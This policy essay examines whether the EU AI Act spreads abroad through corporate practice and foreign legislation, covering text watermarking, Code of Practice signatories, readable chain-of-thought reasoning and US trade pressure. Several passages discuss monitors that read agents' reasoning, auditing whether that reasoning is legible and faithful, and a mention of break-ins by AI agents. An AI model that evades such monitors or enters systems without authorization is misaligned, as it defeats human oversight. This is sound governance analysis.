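L could also be zero or negative, because a hospital or bank that has to answer for what its agents do may pay more for agents whose plans its staff can read. Siegmann and Anderljung's argument about the CE mark would apply too. A hospital can't easily tell whether an agent's stated reasons were the real ones, so an EU certificate confirming this might help sell the product outside Europe.

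If a readable model raised the hypothetical company's sales outside Europe by 1%, the company would gain €200 million a year at a cost of €10 million. It would sell that model everywhere, even if producing a second version cost nothing. Any sales increase above 0.05% would be enough to justify this.

A company in that position would hardly need a law, though. If its customers wanted readable reasoning and could recognise it, the company would already be selling it. So the law would matter mainly where customers want readable reasoning but can't recognise it, or where each developer is waiting for the others to offer it first. Businesses that build products on someone else's model are a more practical source of demand. Those with European customers need a model that complies, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought this might lead developers to make their general-purpose models meet some EU requirements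 by default.

Most buyers don't seem to choose a model for its reasoning text. Anthropic's most capable models leave the text out unless a customer changes the setting, and OpenAI doesn't offer the raw version, so few buyers can be comparing models on it. Demand for readable reasoning may be much stronger for agents that control money or machinery than for a chatbot that plans holidays. A company could then offer a readable version as an option everywhere and make it compulsory only in Europe. It would have built both versions for commercial reasons, so D would drop out of the calculation, and the European rule would have little influence on what customers elsewhere received.

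## How AI companies have responded to the EU's rules

Parts of the AI Act now apply, so companies' behavior can be compared with what researchers expected. In 2022, when the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some high-risk systems, a category they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought it most likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers, some legal technology and a few biometric systems. They thought it might also extend to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

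Alex Engler, writing for Brookings that year, expected a smaller effect. He agreed that makers of physical goods such as medical devices would probably follow the EU's rules worldwide to avoid running separate production lines. But he thought developers of most software not built into such goods, such as tools that screen CVs, would meet the rules in Europe and only selectively elsewhere. He also expected foreign companies and governments to influence the technical standards while European bodies were writing them, so the rules that spread would be partly foreign in origin.

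Most of this disagreement is about high-risk systems, whose rules don't apply yet. So far companies have had to respond to the duties on general-purpose models and, since August 2026, to the rules on notices and marking. They have been under little pressure. Axios reported in *Europe's AI Act gets real*, published after the August 2026 deadline, that the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct.

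### Who signed the Code of Practice

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code for general-purpose models, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. They include most of the American companies with highly capable models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and France's Mistral AI.

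Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The chapter it signed contains everything the Code has on chains of thought. xAI seems to have found safety commitments easier to accept than disclosure about training data and copyright, which suggests that reporting on reasoning wasn't its main objection.

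Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. All three companies must still comply with the Act for any model they put on the EU market.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make commitments only for Europe, but they also sell the models they evaluate and document under the code in countries such as Brazil and Japan.

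The signatories are also watching the companies that stayed out. Some have proposed or adopted "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer might release a less safe model if competitors had already done so. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and told them that a company could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. If a rival's model reasoned in a form nobody could read and won customers because it was faster, a signatory might try to use the clause to justify doing the same, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the circumstances were exceptional.

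### One watermarking rule and two responses

The clearest test so far is text watermarking. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and a second voluntary code, separate from the one on general-purpose models, sets out how. Around 190 organisations signed it, including Anthropic. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's method.

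A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. At many points several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey", and a random number determines which one it writes. Anthropic replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can work out which choices it would have produced and estimate how likely it is that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the text. The method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

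This kind of watermarking changes only how the software picks among words the model has already proposed. A company can therefore add it without retraining the model, and should find it cheap to limit the watermark to Europe.

Anthropic nevertheless applied the watermark worldwide, saying it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and would keep evaluating other approaches. In the formula's terms, D was small but larger than the alternative, because Anthropic reports no effect on quality and a negligible effect on speed, and it doesn't charge more for marked text. L and V were close to zero. By December 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covered all current models and many older ones, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

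OpenAI took a different approach two months later. In October 2026 it began to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for eligible users in the EU. ChatGPT users in the United States get unmarked text. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world.

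Two companies with similar products responded differently to the same law. Part of the reason may be technical, since a chatbot company knows roughly where its account holders are, while a company that sells access to a model may know nothing about its customers' customers. OpenAI limited the watermark geographically when it knew where users were, and let its business customers decide when it didn't. But Anthropic has similar information about its own chatbot's users, so this can't be the whole explanation.

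OpenAI was also less keen on the technology. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and said that views on their benefits were still developing. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken the watermark. A company with these doubts has little reason to watermark text for people who haven't asked for it.

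Some customers may dislike Anthropic's text watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release written by staff and only tidied up by Claude could test as AI-generated. The EU AI Act exempts text that a model has merely proofread, and Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, criticised Anthropic for marking it anyway. Anthropic says the watermark only affects words Claude chooses, so a lightly corrected text usually contains too few of them for the watermark to be detected. Translations do carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

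Customers outside Europe who want unmarked text can now get it from OpenAI. If enough of them switch, L will no longer be zero for Anthropic, and the company may find a way to limit the watermark by region after all, much as Airbnb withdrew the erasure right it had briefly given everyone.

Marks on images and audio have met less resistance. OpenAI tells customers in its AI Act guidance that these outputs already carry embedded marks, and it was adding signed origin data to ChatGPT's images before the EU's duty applied. Google's marking system, SynthID, covers text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Google was testing its text watermark on live users by 2024, so little of that work can be credited to the EU.

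Visible notices may have spread further. Amy Worley, a data protection specialist at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, told Axios that the notices the Act requires had already spread, and that watermarks could also help companies defend themselves in court. She gave no count, and nobody seems to have published one. Siegmann and Anderljung gave worldwide labelling a "modest chance", which looks about right for hidden marks in text, since one of the two companies is extending them and the other is not.

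### Safety frameworks and reports about reasoning

Companies' safety policies generally apply worldwide. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and other legal requirements. It builds on the company's Preparedness Framework, which describes how OpenAI evaluates and manages serious risks from its models. OpenAI first published that earlier framework in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The Code probably changed how the company documents its safety work more than the work itself. California also passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report on their safety measures.

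The training-data summaries are better evidence of a European influence, because Article 53 requires them and OpenAI says it publishes them for that reason. Anyone can read them, so an American novelist who wants to know what kinds of text went into a model benefits as much as a French one, without needing a law in her own country. Their value depends on how much they contain, and Tech Policy Press has published an argument that the big developers are skirting the requirement.

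OpenAI has published a report on how legible GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is, and Google DeepMind has done the same for Gemini 4 Argon, but it is hard to connect these reports to the EU's rules. The companies released them worldwide, and researchers at both had already called for such disclosures in 2025 for their own reasons. OpenAI's guidance on the AI Act covers safety frameworks, training data and content marking, but does not mention readable reasoning.

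Signatories send their reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a signatory described a loss of legibility in detail or judged it too small to report.

### What companies write about the Act

Of the companies that cite the EU AI Act in their public disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation. This is the most quoted statistic on the Act's influence, and Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* presents it as a sign that Brussels is beginning to set a global standard.

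The share of companies citing the EU AI Act that are from outside the EU depends partly on how many companies in the sample are from outside the EU. If 90% of the sample were, and companies everywhere were equally likely to cite the Act, then 90% of those citing it would be too. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, of which 676 are in Europe, not counting the UK. Some of these may be Swiss or Norwegian, so EU companies make up at most 23% of the sample and the others at least 77%.

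The Foundation found that 13% of companies publicly adhere to any AI governance framework and that 53% of those cite the Act. About 205 companies therefore cite it, roughly 109 in the EU and 96 elsewhere. The table shows the share of companies in each group that cite the Act.

| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Citing the Act (approximate) | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At most 676 | 109 | At least 16% |
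| Outside the EU | At least 2,296 | 96 | At most about 4% |
| North America only | 600 | 38 | 6% |
| Asia only | 1,279 | 27 | 2% |

An EU company is therefore about four times as likely as a company elsewhere to cite the Act. In one place the Foundation gives the share of companies with a framework as 28.7%, which doesn't fit its other figures. Using that figure would more than double every rate in the table but leave the ratio between them unchanged.

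The Act's influence is strongest, as one would expect, among American information technology companies. One in five of those in the sample cites it, a higher share than the average for EU companies of all kinds. American firms as a whole make up 35% of the non-EU companies that cite it. The Foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based", which is a fairer summary than the headline figure.

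The sample also leans towards companies that do business in Europe. The Foundation chose the largest firms in each sector, by market value and number of employees, and aimed for about 60% from developed markets. A typical mid-sized firm in Peru or Vietnam would be much less likely to mention a European law.

A company that mentions the AI Act may still not follow it outside Europe. For example, a Japanese robot maker that sells in Germany might write that it adheres to the Act. The Act binds the company for its German sales, and the statement may refer only to those. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that firms outside the EU face the same obligations if their systems are used in the EU. For multinationals, the second statement is usually correct. Finding a de facto effect would require checking what the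 robot maker gives its customers in Japan.

The Foundation's method could not answer that question. The Foundation had a language model read companies' reports and web pages and fill in a survey where the text gave clear evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the results, and companies could correct their own entries. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies publish, but Frankenreiter's study of privacy policies is a reason not to infer more from it.

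The EU Act is the AI governance framework companies cite most often. Among companies that name a framework, 53% name the Act, 12% the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and 10% the international ISO/IEC standards. But few companies have actual checks in place. Hajdari reports the Foundation's finding that only 12.4% of companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Readable AI reasoning does not help a company if nobody there reviews it.

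### Products that Europeans got late or in a different form

Companies sometimes do the opposite of what the Brussels effect predicts, keeping a product out of Europe or giving Europeans a separate version. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes how some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by going to court, while others redesigned only their European services. Critics of the AI Act often cite such cases, but several of the best known arose under other laws.

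| Product | What happened in Europe | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about a month | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Google launched it in the EU about two months after most other countries | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, 2024 | Meta excluded people and companies in the EU from the licence | Mainly GDPR |
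| OpenAI's text watermark, 2026 | Only ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU get it by default | AI Act |

The first four decisions came before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Those on ChatGPT, Bard and Llama concerned personal data, including whether Meta could train its Llama models on Europeans' posts. Apple's dispute was about competition. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals, and Apple argued that this would put its users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, saw Apple's announcement as a sign that it was trying to shut out competitors.

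Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays, so their explanations call for some caution. In the case of privacy law, however, independent evidence supports them. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on a study that found these rules slow the rollout of large language models in Europe.

The outcome in Italy was closer to a Brussels effect. Italy allowed ChatGPT back after OpenAI added privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. In the same week, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The setting was cheap to build and useful to Americans too, though OpenAI might have added it anyway.

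None of the four companies built a separate base model for Europe. They delayed a release, changed a licence, or made a superficial change to the product. OpenAI's watermark is the only response in the table that the AI Act caused, and it gave Europeans an extra feature without taking the product away. A requirement to make models' reasoning readable would be harder to meet with that kind of change, so companies may be more likely to respond with delays, as Apple did.

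### Developers with less to lose in Europe

A company will accept a lot of trouble to keep customers who bring in a large part of its revenue. Siegmann and Anderljung's estimate that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market is four years old, and the leading developers don't publish European revenue, though OpenAI has given a rough indication of use. Under an EU law on online platforms, it reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. In October 2025 it claimed 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT worldwide.

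That works out at 15%, but the two numbers measure different things. The total counts weekly rather than monthly users, which makes the European share look too big, and the European figure counts only people who use search, which makes the share look too small. A share near the old estimate is plausible, and would be enough to keep OpenAI in Europe under any rule now in the Act.

Other developers depend on Europe much less. Chinese companies have a large home market with its own rules, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release many models with *open weights*, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. Developers earn nothing from most European users of these models, so losing those users costs them little.

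European regulators have limited control over a model that people can download. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot app, but Italians could still download the model itself or use copies that American companies hosted. The AI Office can restrict a model on the EU market and fine its developer, but it can't recall files that people have already saved.

Developers can also exclude Europe in a model's licence. Meta did this with its image-handling Llama models, and Tencent, another Chinese company, has released models whose licence doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that second company takes on the duties of the model's provider, even though it had no part in training the model and may know little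 about how it reasons.

Open weights affect the two kinds of rule in this section differently. A watermark like Anthropic's depends on the software that picks each word, and users who download a model control that software, so they can leave the watermark out. Readable reasoning, if a developer trained it into the model, would be part of the downloaded file and would reach users in every country at once. To offer a different version in one region, the developer would have to publish a second file, which everyone could also download. Users could still retrain the model to reason more tersely, but most probably wouldn't.

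Open weights would be a good way to spread a requirement that AI reasoning be readable if the developers that publish them had a strong reason to comply, but those with the weakest ties to Europe currently have the least reason. If those developers offered faster models with unreadable reasoning, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would risk losing customers outside the EU by selling only a readable version. Inside the EU, a hospital could run one of the unreadable models on its own machines, and European regulators would find it much easier to enforce the rules against the hospital than against the developer.

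## Whether other governments copy the rule or resist it

A developer that earns little in Europe can ignore a European rule on readable reasoning, but would find the same rule much harder to ignore if its own government adopted it. A de jure Brussels effect could therefore reach companies such as DeepSeek that a de facto effect would probably miss. Since 2024, several governments have passed or debated AI laws with European features, but none of the best-known ones requires legible reasoning. Over the same period, the United States has pressed the EU to soften its digital rules.

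### Four routes from an EU law to a foreign one

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels through which an EU law can lead another country to adopt a similar law. In the *blueprint* channel, a government copies the EU law because it seems to suit the government's aims. This is more likely if the EU legislated first and promotes its approach abroad. Legislators in California, Massachusetts and Maine cited REACH, the EU's chemicals law, when they reformed their own rules. China has drawn on EU rules on competition, toy safety and the labelling of genetically modified food.

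The *multilateral* channel runs through international bodies. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Much of their content reappeared in the AI principles of the OECD, which 42 countries signed, and those principles heavily influenced a declaration by the G20 group of large economies. The EU has also had a strong position in ISO, the international standards body, partly because American standard-setting is decentralised. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to have less influence over AI standards, since the United States and China now treat them as a matter of national security.

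Through the *de facto* channel, companies that already follow the EU rule lobby their own governments to adopt it. In the one clear example, European companies subject to the EU's environmental management scheme worked with environmental groups to spread it, and ISO adopted a standard copied from it in 1996. After the GDPR took effect, the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for a similar American law, but Siegmann and Anderljung couldn't tell how much lobbying followed the speeches.

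The *conditionality* channel depends on the EU making trade or data transfers easier for countries whose rules match its own, as it does with adequacy decisions. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable reward.

Similar laws don't prove that one government copied another, because two governments may face the same problem and arrive at the same answer independently. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking who legislated first and looking for a traceable path, such as a legislator who names the source. The requirement to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot fails the first check, because California passed its bot law in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. If other countries adopt such notices, Siegmann and Anderljung would call that a California effect.

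### What four countries took from the AI Act

The table compares three laws and one bill. Brazil's bill passed the Senate in December 2024 and then went to the lower house.

| Country | Resembles the AI Act | Leaves out | Closest thing to a legibility duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (passed December 2024, in force January 2026) | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses and very large models, and labels on AI content | Banned uses and large fines | Operators of high-impact systems must explain results and the main criteria behind them, where technically feasible |
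| Japan (passed May 2025) | Very little | Risk levels, bans and fines | None |
| Vietnam (passed December 2025, in force March 2026) | Levels of risk, checks on high-risk systems, and labels | A list of high-risk uses in the law itself, since the government draws one up separately | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Brazil (Senate bill, 2024) | Banned uses, high-risk uses, duties on general-purpose models, and fines tied to turnover | Much of the EU's product-safety procedure | A right to an explanation of a decision |

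Brazil offers the best evidence for the blueprint channel. In 2021 the lower house passed a lighter bill that left AI mostly to existing regulators, though its rapporteur named the EU's work as the main inspiration. In April 2022 the Senate asked a commission to draft a new bill and consider the EU's plans. Siegmann and Anderljung expected Brazil to keep the lighter approach, but the Senate chose one much closer to the AI Act. Greenleaf counts Chile as another case of legislators copying the Act.

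South Korea passed its law seven months after the EU adopted the AI Act. The two laws have a similar structure, but Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for several years, so the EU's Act may have influenced the law's form more than the decision to pass one. The Korean law is much weaker. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

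The Korean explanation duty is the closest of these rules to the subject of readable reasoning. A bank in Seoul that rejects a loan would have to explain the outcome and the main criteria behind it, but only as far as this is technically feasible. If the bank switched to a credit model that nobody could interpret, it would probably have to explain less to the applicant. A legibility requirement would instead restrict which models the bank could use.

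Japan asks companies to cooperate with the government's AI policy, but its law has no penalties. This doesn't fit well with the prediction that countries with close trade ties to the EU would be the most likely to copy its rules. Japan did raise its data protection standards when it could expect an EU adequacy decision in return. The contrast suggests that the reward mattered, though one country is limited evidence.

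The other two channels have produced little so far. No major AI company is known for urging foreign governments to adopt the AI Act, and the main international agreement, a Council of Europe treaty, contains only general principles on transparency and oversight.

All of these governments borrowed from an EU law that doesn't require legible reasoning, so they had no such rule to copy. If the EU wrote one, South Korea and Brazil would be the most likely of the four to consider it, because Korean law already requires explanations and the Brazilian bill would too. Even then, a government can adopt a European duty but attach a fine too small to change what a large developer does, as South Korea did.

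### China as a rival model

China regulated AI before the EU did, through a series of narrow rules. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023 and on public generative AI services in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these early rules made China less likely to copy the EU on AI, although it had copied EU rules in other fields.

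Some Chinese rules require transparency. Services must tell users how their recommendation systems work and let them turn recommendations off. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion must file details with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. But the rules focus on what systems produce and how it affects society. The draft deepfake rules, for instance, prohibited content that incited subversion of state power or harmed people's reputations. No Chinese rule requires a model to reason in a form that its supervisors can read.

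Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that Chinese rules would spread through companies' choices, since most companies already make a separate product for China. They thought the rules were more likely to influence governments that share the Chinese Communist Party's aims. Vietnam is also a one-party state, but its AI law sorts systems by risk, as the EU's does. Chinese rules seem more likely to spread through the models that Chinese developers export. If China ever required readable reasoning, users in other countries would get it through the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish for download.

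### A law that may export weak protection

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect parts of the AI Act to become a global standard and think this could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. They note that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and built it like a product safety law.

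Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works well for a toy that might choke a child, but less well for a hiring system that puts one group of applicants at a slight disadvantage each time, because no single decision looks serious and the harm accumulates. Almada and Radu also object that companies and private standards bodies decide what the Act's abstract requirements mean in practice, and that the public has little access to their discussions.

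The weakness could then spread in two ways. A company may apply the Act's technical standards worldwide, and customers may take the certificate as proof that the system respects people's rights. Or a country with few AI specialists may copy the Act to save itself the work. Most countries could legislate on rights directly, so those that copy the Act would be accepting a constraint that applies only to the EU.

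Almada and Radu's main example is the Council of Europe treaty, which they examined in draft. Its early text set principles for all AI systems, including human dignity and equality, whereas the Act concentrates on high-risk ones. The EU was using its influence to bring this human rights treaty closer to the Act, which is a product safety law. EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for them, and under a draft of its instructions it was to seek a treaty fully compatible with the Act.

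The criticism applies to some parts of a legibility requirement more than others. Whether an engineer can read an agent's plan is a technical property that a standard could describe and a laboratory could test, so product safety law would suit it fairly well. The rejected loan applicant has more to lose from this approach, because she needs a true account of her own case. The larger danger is that European bodies set a weak standard. If they decided that a tidy list of factors was enough for people to "interpret" a system's output, other countries that accepted the certificate would also accept that definition.

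Brazil has partly avoided this side effect. Its Senate kept the idea of risk levels but gave more space to individual rights, including the rights to contest a decision and to have a person review it. Almada and Radu thought the side effect was less likely when governments copy the law than when companies do, and Brazil's example is consistent with that.

### Whether any government sets the rule

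Crum doubts that the Act is a finished model that others could adopt. Much of it sets procedures and leaves companies to assess their own systems, document their choices and justify them. It also contains two quite different strategies, with national authorities supervising high-risk systems and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. Crum thinks one of these may eventually dominate, but legislators elsewhere cannot know which. He expects other governments to adopt the clearer parts, such as the outright bans, more readily.

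Crum also points to the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which echoed many of the Act's concerns without naming it as a source. China and every EU member signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. He reads this as evidence that governments broadly share some goals but do not treat the EU as the authority on how to reach them.

His argument about the market is less secure. He expected AI to be less concentrated than online platforms, since a customer can replace one model with another fairly easily, and he concluded that companies could separate their markets. Almada and Radu reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because small developers build on models from a few large suppliers and can't make a European version of something they don't control. Both can be right, he about applications, which are numerous and easy to adapt, and they about the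 underlying models. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, identified only 12 developers that had probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The record since 2024 mostly supports Crum. Japan declined the European approach, China had its own, and South Korea adopted the outline but left out the bans. But the EU did supply the idea behind several of these laws, that a government should identify risky uses of AI and put heavier duties on them. The idea even reached Colorado, which passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in May 2024 and later postponed it. A legislature that accepts this idea could include a legibility requirement among those duties.

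### American pressure on European rules

The US government has mainly attacked the EU's laws on large platforms. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. They wanted him to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair to American business.

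Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and said he expected to impose substantial tariffs soon, according to a Chinese business report (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget.

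Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. Of the 12 developers above the threshold, seven are American and one is European, so American companies carry most of the cost of the strictest duties. She also objects that the EU calculates fines from a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's turnover in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year.

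The penalties could be heavy. The 7% maximum that Nagrath cites would be almost $20 billion for Microsoft, though it applies only to banned uses of AI. The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is still about two-thirds of that AI revenue. But American companies carry most of the burden because they sell most of the AI that Europeans use, and a Chinese company with the same sales would have the same duties. Basing fines on worldwide revenue also gives the EU leverage over companies that earn little in Europe.

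Nagrath's more serious point is that Chinese chatbot developers can largely ignore the Act while they compete for customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, because their chatbots receive only 0.03% of Europe's chatbot traffic. That figure leaves out models that people download, but such rivals still make it more expensive for other developers to sell one compliant version worldwide.

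### Federal moves against state laws

The Trump administration has also opposed AI regulation by American states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has since proposed a national framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The framework was still a proposal in July 2026.

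These efforts matter for the Brussels effect because Siegmann and Anderljung thought European ideas were most likely to reach federal law through the states. California or another state would pass rules like the EU's, and large companies, already bound by them, would ask Congress for a national version. A federal law that overrode state laws would close that route. Companies' lobbying might speed up such a law, since a company subject to several state laws can gain from a single national law, and gain more if the national law is weak.

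### The White House accord

The administration's own approach to AI safety is voluntary. In May 2026 several leading developers agreed to give a government testing centre early access to their models, and an executive order the following month formalised pre-release review without making it mandatory. According to the consultancy EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

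On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
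- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

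The companies added dates in December, agreeing to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The plans for internal controls are supposed to cover how companies will "monitor the alignment of models", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

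Readable reasoning could matter under the accord in the same indirect way as under the EU's Code of Practice. If a company's main control is a monitor that reads its agents' chains of thought, an auditor testing that control has to check whether the text is legible and faithful. But the published commitments don't cover legibility, and a company could rely on other controls. The Code also gives outside evaluators access to chains of thought where they exist and requires signatories to report to the AI Office, while the accord has no equivalent authority behind it.

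The accord's signatories also differ from the Code's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed both. Meta, which refused the Code, signed the accord, as did Elon Musk's xAI, which had accepted only the Code's safety chapter. Nvidia is the accord's sixth signatory. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord.

The accord doesn't contradict European law, so a company can follow both and may well use the same staff and auditors for each. But it competes with the Act as a model for other governments. A minister in Jakarta or Nairobi who wants to show concern about AI can now point to an American arrangement that costs the state almost nothing and doesn't antagonize Washington. The accord's weakness is that companies can drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

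### How pressure changes what companies expect

A company sells a compliant version worldwide only if it has made one for Europe, which it does only if it expects the rule to be enforced. American pressure works mainly by weakening that expectation.

Suppose the invented company, with worldwide sales of €23.5 billion, could make a readable European version of its agent for €50 million a year. The maximum fine, 3% of those sales, would be €705 million. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance each year of paying that fine, the expected cost of ignoring the rule is about €70 million a year, so it complies. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is about €35 million, so on this calculation the company would save money by ignoring the rule, and it would have no compliant version to sell to anyone. The break-even chance is about 7%.

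Real companies also care about their reputations, and the AI Office can do more than fine them. If it took the model off the European market, the company would lose all its European profit, about €1 billion a year at a 30% margin. Only that threat is large enough to make companies comply with an expensive rule, such as one that required a separate training run. But removing the model is also the measure most likely to provoke retaliation, so companies have the most reason to doubt the EU would do it.

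Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted by 冯, expected US retaliation under Section 301 to hit European exporters far removed from technology. In June 2026 Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on French champagne and wine over France's tax on digital companies. Such threats give winegrowers a reason to lobby against enforcement, while the public benefit of readable AI reasoning is spread across many people and hard to see.

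The Commission fined Google two days after the lawmakers' demand became public, which is evidence on the other side. But it may feel freer to act under the Digital Markets Act because the duties there are specific. Nobody has yet defined how legible a model's reasoning must be, so a regulator expecting a trade dispute would probably choose a clearer case.

Uncertainty about whether the EU will keep a rule can limit its influence abroad as much as weakness in the rule itself. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, so one that thinks the EU may postpone or dilute a legibility rule has good reason to train the model it prefers and wait. Foreign legislators face a similar choice, because a government that copies a strict rule just before the EU relaxes it will leave its own companies with the heavier burden.

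### Why the EU loosened its own rules

Outside pressure only partly explains the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission cited the missing standards and Europe's need to become more competitive, and it had promised to cut companies' administrative costs by at least 25%. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that complicated rules were holding European technology companies back. He also reported that 70% of the foundation models produced since 2017 came from the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

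More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's plans in November 2025, arguing that it was presenting cuts to people's protection as technical simplification. Critics also dispute that regulation explains why Europe's AI companies lag. They point to other causes that Draghi himself listed, including scarce investment and expensive energy. The high-risk rules did not yet apply when the Commission proposed delaying them, so they can't have caused much of the gap, although companies may have held back in anticipation. The delay was hardest on firms that had already paid to prepare.

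Crum reports that American pressure and complaints from European companies together led the Commission to consider a pause. The two influences are hard to separate, but the content of the Omnibus suggests that the European complaints counted for more. The Omnibus delayed duties that affect thousands of European firms, but it left the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, although these fall mainly on American developers. It also gave the AI Office more power.

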